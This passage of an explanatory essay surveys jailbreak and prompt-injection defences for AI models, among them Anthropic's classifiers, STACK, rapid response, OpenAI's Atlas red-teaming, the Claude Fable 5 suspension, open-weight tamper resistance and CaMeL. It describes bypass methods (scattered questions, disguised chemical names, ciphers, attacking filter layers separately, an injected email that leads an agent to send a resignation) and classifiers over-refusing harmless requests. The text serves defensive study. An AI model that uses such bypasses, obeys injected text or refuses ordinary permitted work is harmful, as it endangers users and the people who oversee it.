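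Simon Willison, a software blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, since a technique that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because a novice following a long technical process needs reliable answers at nearly every step. Their most successful tester got full detail on six of the ten questions. If a novice had an independent 60 per cent chance of getting a full answer at each of ten steps, they would get all ten 0.6 per cent of the time. But the steps may not be independent, and someone who gets six answers from Claude might find the other four elsewhere.

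The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of all traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a more lenient version with smaller classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page accompanying the paper, reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the prompts' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance.

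The 4.4 per cent is the share of attempts that succeeded in a fixed set of attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

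Anthropic points out that real attackers would have a harder time. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have updated them and investigated accounts that kept triggering them. But a determined group could work for much longer than a week.

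### A classifier that reads both sides

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and ask the model to reassemble them, so the input classifier never received the question in one piece. An attacker could also have the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to an output classifier that checked it without the prompt.

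These disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack that combined a scattered question with a disguised answer, and to 49 per cent under another. The attacker gets worse advice, but the gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise would weaken the model less.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This took 50 per cent more computation, because a larger model now had to check the output. To reduce the computation, the developers put a less demanding classifier in front of it, which checks everything and passes about 10 per cent of traffic to the exchange classifier. Because this first classifier passes suspicious exchanges on instead of refusing them, it can raise many false alarms without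 annoying users.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, much as the simple spam filter does with the weights of words. The total gives a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe needs very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

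The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of their scores:

score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1 per cent. The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

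| Design | Relative cost of the safeguard | Attempts by testers | Serious jailbreaks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The newer designs clearly cost less to run, but it is less certain that they are more robust, because testers found few jailbreaks. The three designs that read both sides of the exchange had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all four were equally robust and jailbreaks turned up at random, a gap at least that large in favour of the newer designs would appear about one time in twenty. That is fair evidence that reading both sides helps. There is hardly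 any evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break. The design with the probe had one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but at the rate of the other two exchange designs, testers would find one or none nearly half the time. The tests also differed in their questions, their rewards and the Claude models being guarded.

Anthropic says the final design refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, 87 per cent fewer than the original design's 0.38 per cent. But a rebuilt version of the original design refused only 0.073 per cent in the new tests, so changes in training or calibration probably account for most of the drop.

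Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid testers' failure to find one is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers would withstand experts with such tools, such as the AISI team whose Boundary Point search beat a version of them.

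### Why layers do not multiply protection

Most companies with strong safeguards combine several. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but the next slice may cover them. Combining safeguards helps less when they share the same weaknesses.

Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past both 1 per cent of the time. But suppose that 8 per cent of attacks use a cipher that neither filter can read. Each filter may still miss only 10 per cent overall, yet together they now miss just over 8 per cent. In general, if each filter misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

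m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With m = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the prototype test. Against the model's safety training alone, 14 per cent of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier cut it further to 0.5 per cent. The output classifier let through a quarter of the successful attacks that had got past the input classifier. Judging how independent the two classifiers were would also require knowing how many attacks the output classifier misses on its own, which these figures don't include.

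Filters that work differently may be less likely to miss the same attacks. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although all were trained on similar data.

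Even independent filters protect much less against an attacker who can attack them one at a time. Suppose one random phrase in 1,000 gets past the first filter and one in 1,000 gets past the second. An attacker who must find both phrases at once needs about a million tries on average. One who can tell which filter blocked an attempt can find the first phrase in about 1,000 tries, keep it, and find the second in about 1,000 more.

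McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested this approach on a system they built from open models. It used Qwen3-14B to answer questions and a smaller model, prompted with a few examples, to filter inputs and outputs. An established attack, which rewords requests to make them more persuasive, succeeded on 0 per cent of a set of clearly harmful requests, with 40 tries at each. The researchers then kept the rewording to get past the main model and searched separately for text to get past the input filter and the output filter. The combined attack succeeded on 71 per cent.

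Some conditions favoured the defender, whose filters refused 15 per cent of harmless requests, far more than most companies could accept. Others favoured the attacker, who could tell which layer had blocked each attempt and faced an output filter that read only finished answers. Anthropic's classifiers check answers as the model writes them. The models were small, and 71 per cent was the best result from four combinations of attack texts. The search took 507 hours of computing on high-end processors.

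McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack on a stand-in system and transferred it to the target, where it succeeded on 33 per cent of requests. It needed only 40 queries per request, so monitoring would be less likely to catch it. But they chose the best candidates by testing them on each of the target's filters separately, which a real attacker might not be able to do. They acknowledge that this attack would fail against a filter that reads answers as they appear.

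The layers still gave some protection, since 71 per cent was lower than the rewording attack's success rate against the same model without filters. A company can also slow the attacker's search by hiding which layer refused a request. But McKenzie and colleagues report that attacking layers separately also exposed vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, so the method is not limited to small models.

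They disagree with Anthropic about whether an output filter should read the prompt. They left it out so that text written to fool the input filter could not also fool the output filter directly. Anthropic included it because a coded answer may be unintelligible without it. Anthropic's results favour including the prompt, at least when most attackers are people working by hand.

### Expert hours

The number of attempts and success rates are hard to compare between systems, so UK AISI also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the experts found one for every system they tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

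The ten-minute and seven-hour cases that Davies described were both universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The second took about 40 times as long and required a new technique. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and AISI found large differences among systems released at about the same time. Some could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Protection also varied by subject, partly because some filters cover only one subject. Models whose weights anyone can download were especially hard to protect, since users can switch the filters off.

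More capable models were not reliably safer. In a comparison based on a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can decode a message that the filter cannot. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

Later results show the same unevenness. In May 2026, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express said that AISI had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. This figure is not directly comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse, because companies may defend the two subjects differently. But it is no evidence that the earlier rise had continued, since another forty-fold increase would have turned seven hours into nearly 300.

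FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind STACK, measured the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. According to its July press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200.

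FAR.AI calls this test "a floor, not a ceiling" because it used only known techniques. In August, a Russian-language post on МирТесен reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with hacking. The post is secondhand and doesn't say how many hours this took, but the result would be compatible with FAR.AI's, since AISI's experts also invent new techniques.

### What the hours leave out

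Expert hours measure how long skilled people with good tools take to find the first technique that works. AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack. But a novice who obtains a finished jailbreak might need only a minute to copy a technique that took seven hours to find.

The number of hours also depends on whose time is counted. The 3,700 hours in Anthropic's public challenge are the total for all 339 participants, or about 11 each. Cunningham and colleagues' average of 27 hours for universal jailbreaks of the older design includes only the time reported by the people who found them. Neither figure is directly comparable with AISI's seven hours.

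Automation further complicates measuring a guard's resistance in hours, because a program can make far more attempts in an hour than a person typing. The New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts use a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until one worked.

AISI also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate how much risk it poses, because the answer might be wrong or a novice might be unable to use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating scheme for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks that accounts for more of these factors. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the scheme scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The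 hours experts spend finding a jailbreak mainly affect the last score. A jailbreak that took weeks to discover would still score zero for added capability if an attacker could get the same help from existing tools.

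## Finding and closing holes after release

Testers with enough time have found a way past most safeguards, so a company also has to close holes quickly. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can change the safeguards for every user at once. When a tester finds a hole or an outsider reports one, the company decides how serious it is. It then collects or generates examples of the attack, retrains the safeguard on them, and tests the new version on ordinary requests as well as attacks. The new version often refuses some harmless requests that the old one allowed, and correcting that takes another round of retraining and testing.

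For example, a user might report a message that got past a spam filter by spelling "free" as "fr3e". The filter's owner generates similar spellings, such as "f-ree" and "freee", and trains the filter to treat them all like "free". The filter now catches these variants, but it also blocks mail from a shop called Tr3e House.

Noticing a hole can take longer than closing it. Suppose attackers find a new technique every 30 days, and the company takes ten days to notice each one and five to fix it. The system then has an open hole half the time. Halving the repair time cuts that to 42 per cent, while halving the time to notice cuts it to 33 per cent. Repairs are usually easier to speed up than detection, because successful attacks rarely show up in the logs.

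### Learning from a single example

In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed measuring a defence by how quickly it adapts. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even the best static defences within hours of release. Their test covered six known jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, long conversations that drift towards a forbidden subject, and requests hidden inside a programming task.

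The defender received one successful example of each strategy. A language model summarised how each example worked and wrote about 1,000 new jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned an input classifier on these jailbreaks and on ordinary requests, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as many requests as before.

Averaged over three guarded models, this cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by 99.6 per cent. It cut the success rate of variants that the classifier had not been trained on by 93.6 per cent. For the cipher strategy, for example, the training examples shifted letters along the alphabet or replaced them with numbers, and the variant used Morse code. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well on the original strategies but much worse on the variants.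 Generating more examples from each observed attack helped the fine-tuned classifier a great deal.

These results show that a defender can learn a lot from one example, but the test was easier than real use in two ways. The researchers chose the variants beforehand, so no attacker looked for a way round the updated classifier. They also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not in time to stop the answer. That is realistic for some attacks, because a company can run slower checks on stored conversations, but an attack that fools those checks too gives the defender no example to learn from.

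### Automated search by defenders

A company can also look for holes before anyone reports them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a search for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacking model uses to revise its draft, often several times, before producing a final version.

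In one example, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it. It can use the same process on attacks seen in real use. The company has an advantage over outsiders because it does not show them the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI says the search found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

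However, OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the agent became to attack. The Go programs are a reason for caution, because they learned to beat every attacker they trained against but still lost to new ones. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams.

### Rules written from past failures

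Retraining a model takes time, and the company has to repeat it when it replaces the model. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) instead leave the agent's model unchanged and give the agent a growing library of security rules. After each task, a judge reads the full record of the agent's actions. If the judge finds that the agent caused harm, the system then writes a rule stating when it applies, what warning signs to look for and how to respond. The system files similar rules under a more general one, which may also cover variations nobody has tried yet. Before the next task, it picks the three most relevant rules and adds them, with any general rules above them, to the agent's instructions.

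This cut the success rate of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo from 49 per cent to 0.42 per cent, while the best of four other defences cut it to 3.7 per cent. Le and colleagues also ran two adaptive jailbreak attacks, which revise their prompts after each reply from the defended agent. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which these two attacks succeeded.

| Agent's model | Attack | No defence | Best of four other defences | Growing rule library |
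|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The library helped most on DeepSeek, which was by far the easiest of the three to attack with AutoDAN-Turbo. On Kimi K3 it did only slightly better than a defence that looks up fixed safety rules. But rules seem to work better than raw records of past attacks. When the DeepSeek agent could look up only the records, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 42 per cent of requests. Turning the records into rules cut that to 28 per cent, and organising the rules cut it to 18 per cent.

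Most of the benefit came from the first 100 requests. In a separate run on GLM 5.2, X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4 per cent of requests with no defence, 13.4 per cent with a library that stopped growing after the first 100 requests, and 9.4 per cent with a library that kept growing.

Learning also produced false alarms. Some legitimate tasks in one test included steps that look criminal on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked these as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate tasks. The agent's score on harmless tasks fell from 66.9 to 63.1 per cent when the library kept growing, and to 64.7 per cent when it was fixed.

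The attackers in these tests had a limited number of queries and did not try to corrupt the library. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted false experiences in agents that learn from memory, so a defence that rewrites itself after each incident may give attackers something new to poison. The judge and the agent were also the same model, and an attack that deceived both would not lead to a new rule.

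### One real alarm in 106

All these methods depend on noticing attacks, which is hard when nearly all traffic is harmless. A service might receive 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. If its monitor detects 95 per cent of the malicious requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the others, it will raise 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 106 will be real.

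In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of requests that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Because π is tiny here, better detection hardly helps. A monitor that caught every malicious request would still have only one real alarm in 101. Cutting false alarms to 0.01 per cent would raise the share to about one in 12.

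If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes about 840 hours, a full working day for 105 people. The company can first run a slower, more careful classifier on the flagged requests. If that classifier keeps 95 per cent of the real cases and only 1 per cent of the false alarms, the reviewers get about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms. But the two classifiers may make the same mistakes, in which case many more false alarms will remain.

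Judging accounts instead of single requests can help even more. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts that send ten each, and all 100 malicious requests come from ten of those accounts. If the company investigates only accounts with at least three alarms in a day, it will almost certainly catch all ten malicious accounts. If false alarms are independent, an ordinary account has about a one in 8 million chance of reaching three, so the company will investigate an innocent user about once every eight days.

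In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in certain accounts, because people such as toxicologists and security engineers routinely ask questions that raise alarms. Suppose 100 of the accounts belong to such people, and 30 per cent of their requests raise an alarm. About 62 of these accounts will reach three alarms, so the company will have 72 accounts to investigate, of which ten are malicious. That is still one in seven, and a small team could review all 72.

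A pattern of requests can also reveal an attack even if each request looks harmless on its own, as when a fraudster asks separately for a reminder email, a login page and help with bulk mailing. Attackers can respond by spreading their requests across more accounts. If each malicious request in the example came from a different account, no account would reach three alarms, and the company would have to connect the accounts in some other way, perhaps by payment details or the wording of the requests.

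Looking for patterns also requires storing the requests. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this policy "carries real costs" with customers. If someone spread an attack over several months, the stored data would never include more than part of it at a time.

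### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak led the US government to intervene within days of a model's release. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking. Anthropic had set these classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin.

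According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called government officials on the Thursday night about a report by its researchers, who had jailbroken the model. Axios' sources said the capabilities the researchers reached posed a threat to national security. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, Anthropic received an order that put both models under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. Willison's script, which sent Fable a request every minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm.

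The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. The two sides gave different accounts of what had gone wrong.

The government's account came largely from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government acted reluctantly. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* (2026) quotes him as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release. The Executive Brief also mentions a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that officials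 suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In a statement that evening, it said the jailbreak essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known. The company objected that it had received only verbal evidence, and that recalling products over such narrow findings would stop almost every release if regulators applied that standard across the industry. The statement does not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model.

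Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, adds that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had reached only into the safety margin.

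The tests are good evidence that the report itself gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but they do not show what else the technique might have produced from a more capable model. Anthropic lists writing exploits among the high-risk uses that Fable's classifiers are meant to block, so the demonstration was a failure by the company's own rules, even if a harmless one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the government's handling in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (2026), writing, "No good policy gets announced shortly after 5pm eastern on a Friday." Others had already complained that Fable's safeguards blocked too much. The Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor described the reaction to the safeguards as almost entirely negative, according to the Turkish news site Haberler's *Claude Fable 5'in güvenlik korumalarının kırıldığı iddia edildi* (2026).

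Nearly everyone who gave an account had something at stake. Anthropic was losing access to its customers and was reportedly considering a stock market listing. The administration had to justify a drastic order and, as Axios notes, had a long-running dispute with Anthropic over how people may use its models. Amazon's interest is less clear, because as a major investor in Anthropic it stood to lose from the suspension that followed its own report.

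### The repair and its side effects

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes those requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, it says, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The US Department of Commerce, which had issued the order, also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Researchers at the center tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

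The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique as Amazon reported it. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported prompt, not the model's abilities, so Fable can still find the vulnerabilities if a differently worded request gets past the filter. Anthropic gives no figure for variations on the technique, which were the harder half of Peng's test.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder notes that users already found Fable too restrictive before this change. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests are flagged, but at the scale of the earlier example, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would interrupt another 10,000 a day.

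Anthropic later worked to reduce false alarms in biology, where it had launched Fable with almost all questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the system handed about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a less capable model. People can now ask Fable about their lab results, for example, but questions about virology and toxicology still go to the less capable model. Anthropic says the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful material, but gives no detection rates to show whether the change also made attacks easier.

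### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to measure that. In July, Anthropic proposed a scale developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It adds up scores for essentially the same four measures as the Frontier Model Forum's draft: capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

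The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, for example when no quick repair is possible, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

The same jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have scored highly. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

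If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, Amazon's finding also offered no capability gain and would start at level 0. The company that proposed the scale therefore benefits from how it works. The reasoning is still sensible, because blocking one source of a skill does little if attackers have several others. Scores also depend on what assessors know. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but officials suspected that others had already found this one.

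A severity level can help a company decide which jailbreaks to fix first. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against a power grid, Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has also opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

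### Fable after the repair

On 30 June, Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator had claimed to get past its safeguards within 48 hours of release, but Haberler's report of the claim does not show that a single technique worked across a wide range of requests. FAR.AI's test in July also found no universal jailbreak, but evidence published since then shows that Fable fails on many individual requests.

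The largest set comes from Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, who used automated attacks to test three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests (*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). One attack, a tree search, tries several rewordings, keeps the promising ones and builds on them. Another makes a single attempt to present the request persuasively. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

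| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search succeeded | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Single persuasive attempt succeeded | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attack prompts that got any answer | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Tree search, counting only answered prompts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only answered prompts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

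Fable 5 did best overall, and attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time. Much of its advantage against tree search came from not answering. When it did answer, it failed about as often as Opus 4.8.

Its successor, Fable 5.1, did worse. The tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent, but persuasion worked about 18 times as often as before. A company that tested the new model only on the old one's known weaknesses could have missed this.

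Franco used a newer model to attack Fable 5.1 and did not rerun the tests on Fable 5 with it, so a stronger attacker might explain some of the increase. It would not explain why the child-safety result improved. The tests also did not include all the protections in Anthropic's products, such as output filters and monitoring, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

### Why nobody can patch released weights

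All these repairs depend on the company running the model. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer can release a safer version later, but it cannot change or delete the copies people already have, so any hole found in them remains. It also cannot see the requests sent to those copies, and their users have no accounts for it to close.

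The person holding the weights can also fine-tune them on harmful examples until the model stops refusing. Researchers have tried to prevent this by building resistance into the weights before release. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 such defences and identifies two main approaches. One is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other lets the model learn it but is meant to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

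Many of the first kind resemble adversarial training, with the attacker changing weights instead of pixels. Leaving out a term that preserves ordinary performance, the defender looks for weights θ that minimise

max L(θ + δ), with the maximum taken over all δ in Δ.

L is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well, δ is a change to the weights (or, in some defences, to the model's internal activations), and Δ is the set of changes that the defender prepares for. Other defences simulate a short fine-tuning attack and train the model to withstand it. In both cases the defender must choose a limit before release, and an attacker can keep training until the weights have moved beyond it.

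Zloczower and colleagues tested this simply by training for longer. They applied six of the defences to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful questions and answers. They repeated this at three learning rates, which set how much the weights change at each step. A judge model scored the answers to new harmful questions from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to someone intending harm.

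All 72 defended runs ended with a higher score than they started with, by an average of 0.37. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs the score rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as without a defence.

"All 72" somewhat overstates the failure, because the smallest rise was only 0.02. Some attacks also damaged the model. Qwen3 with a defence called VAA ended with a harmfulness score of 0.24, but its accuracy on general questions had fallen from 46 to 26 per cent, so the attacker gained little. On another model, Zephyr, VAA kept the harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout, but the defence itself reduced accuracy. Before any attack, Zephyr answered 43 per cent of the general questions correctly with VAA, compared with 66 per cent without it.

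The researchers ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful examples, and varied only the attack's length and learning rate. A real attacker could also change the data or the training method. Even three passes through 9,000 examples is a limited amount of training, and Zloczower and colleagues do not claim that VAA on Zephyr would withstand a longer attack.

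## Designing systems so that a fooled model can do little harm

A developer can assume that some attack will get past a model's training, filters and patches, and limit what the model can do once fooled. Under the principle that security engineers call least privilege, each part of a system gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, an assistant that can only read a calendar cannot send the calendar to a stranger, no matter how many times an attacker fools it.

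### One channel for instructions and data

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose a website builds the command "find the customer called ..." by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a name followed by a command to delete all orders, in the right notation, can get the database to carry out both. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as a value to look up, even if it contains a valid command.

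A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's then reach the model in the same form. Developers can mark a passage as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

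*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as they fixed SQL injection. In it, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary one, but he sees no equivalent repair for a language model. His argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof, so a different kind of model might not have this weakness. Many prompt-injection detectors have been broken, which is consistent with his argument.

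David C recommends restricting a system's actions with ordinary program code. He also endorses the rule that when a model reads someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. Anyone can email a company, so a model that reads incoming mail should be able to do no more than a stranger could. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

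Applied strictly, the rule stops an assistant from doing much of what people want, such as reading an email and then acting on it. A system called CaMeL tries to allow both.

### CaMeL on a single request

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this idea into CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

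Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through one of their examples. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

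```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("document Bob wanted", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

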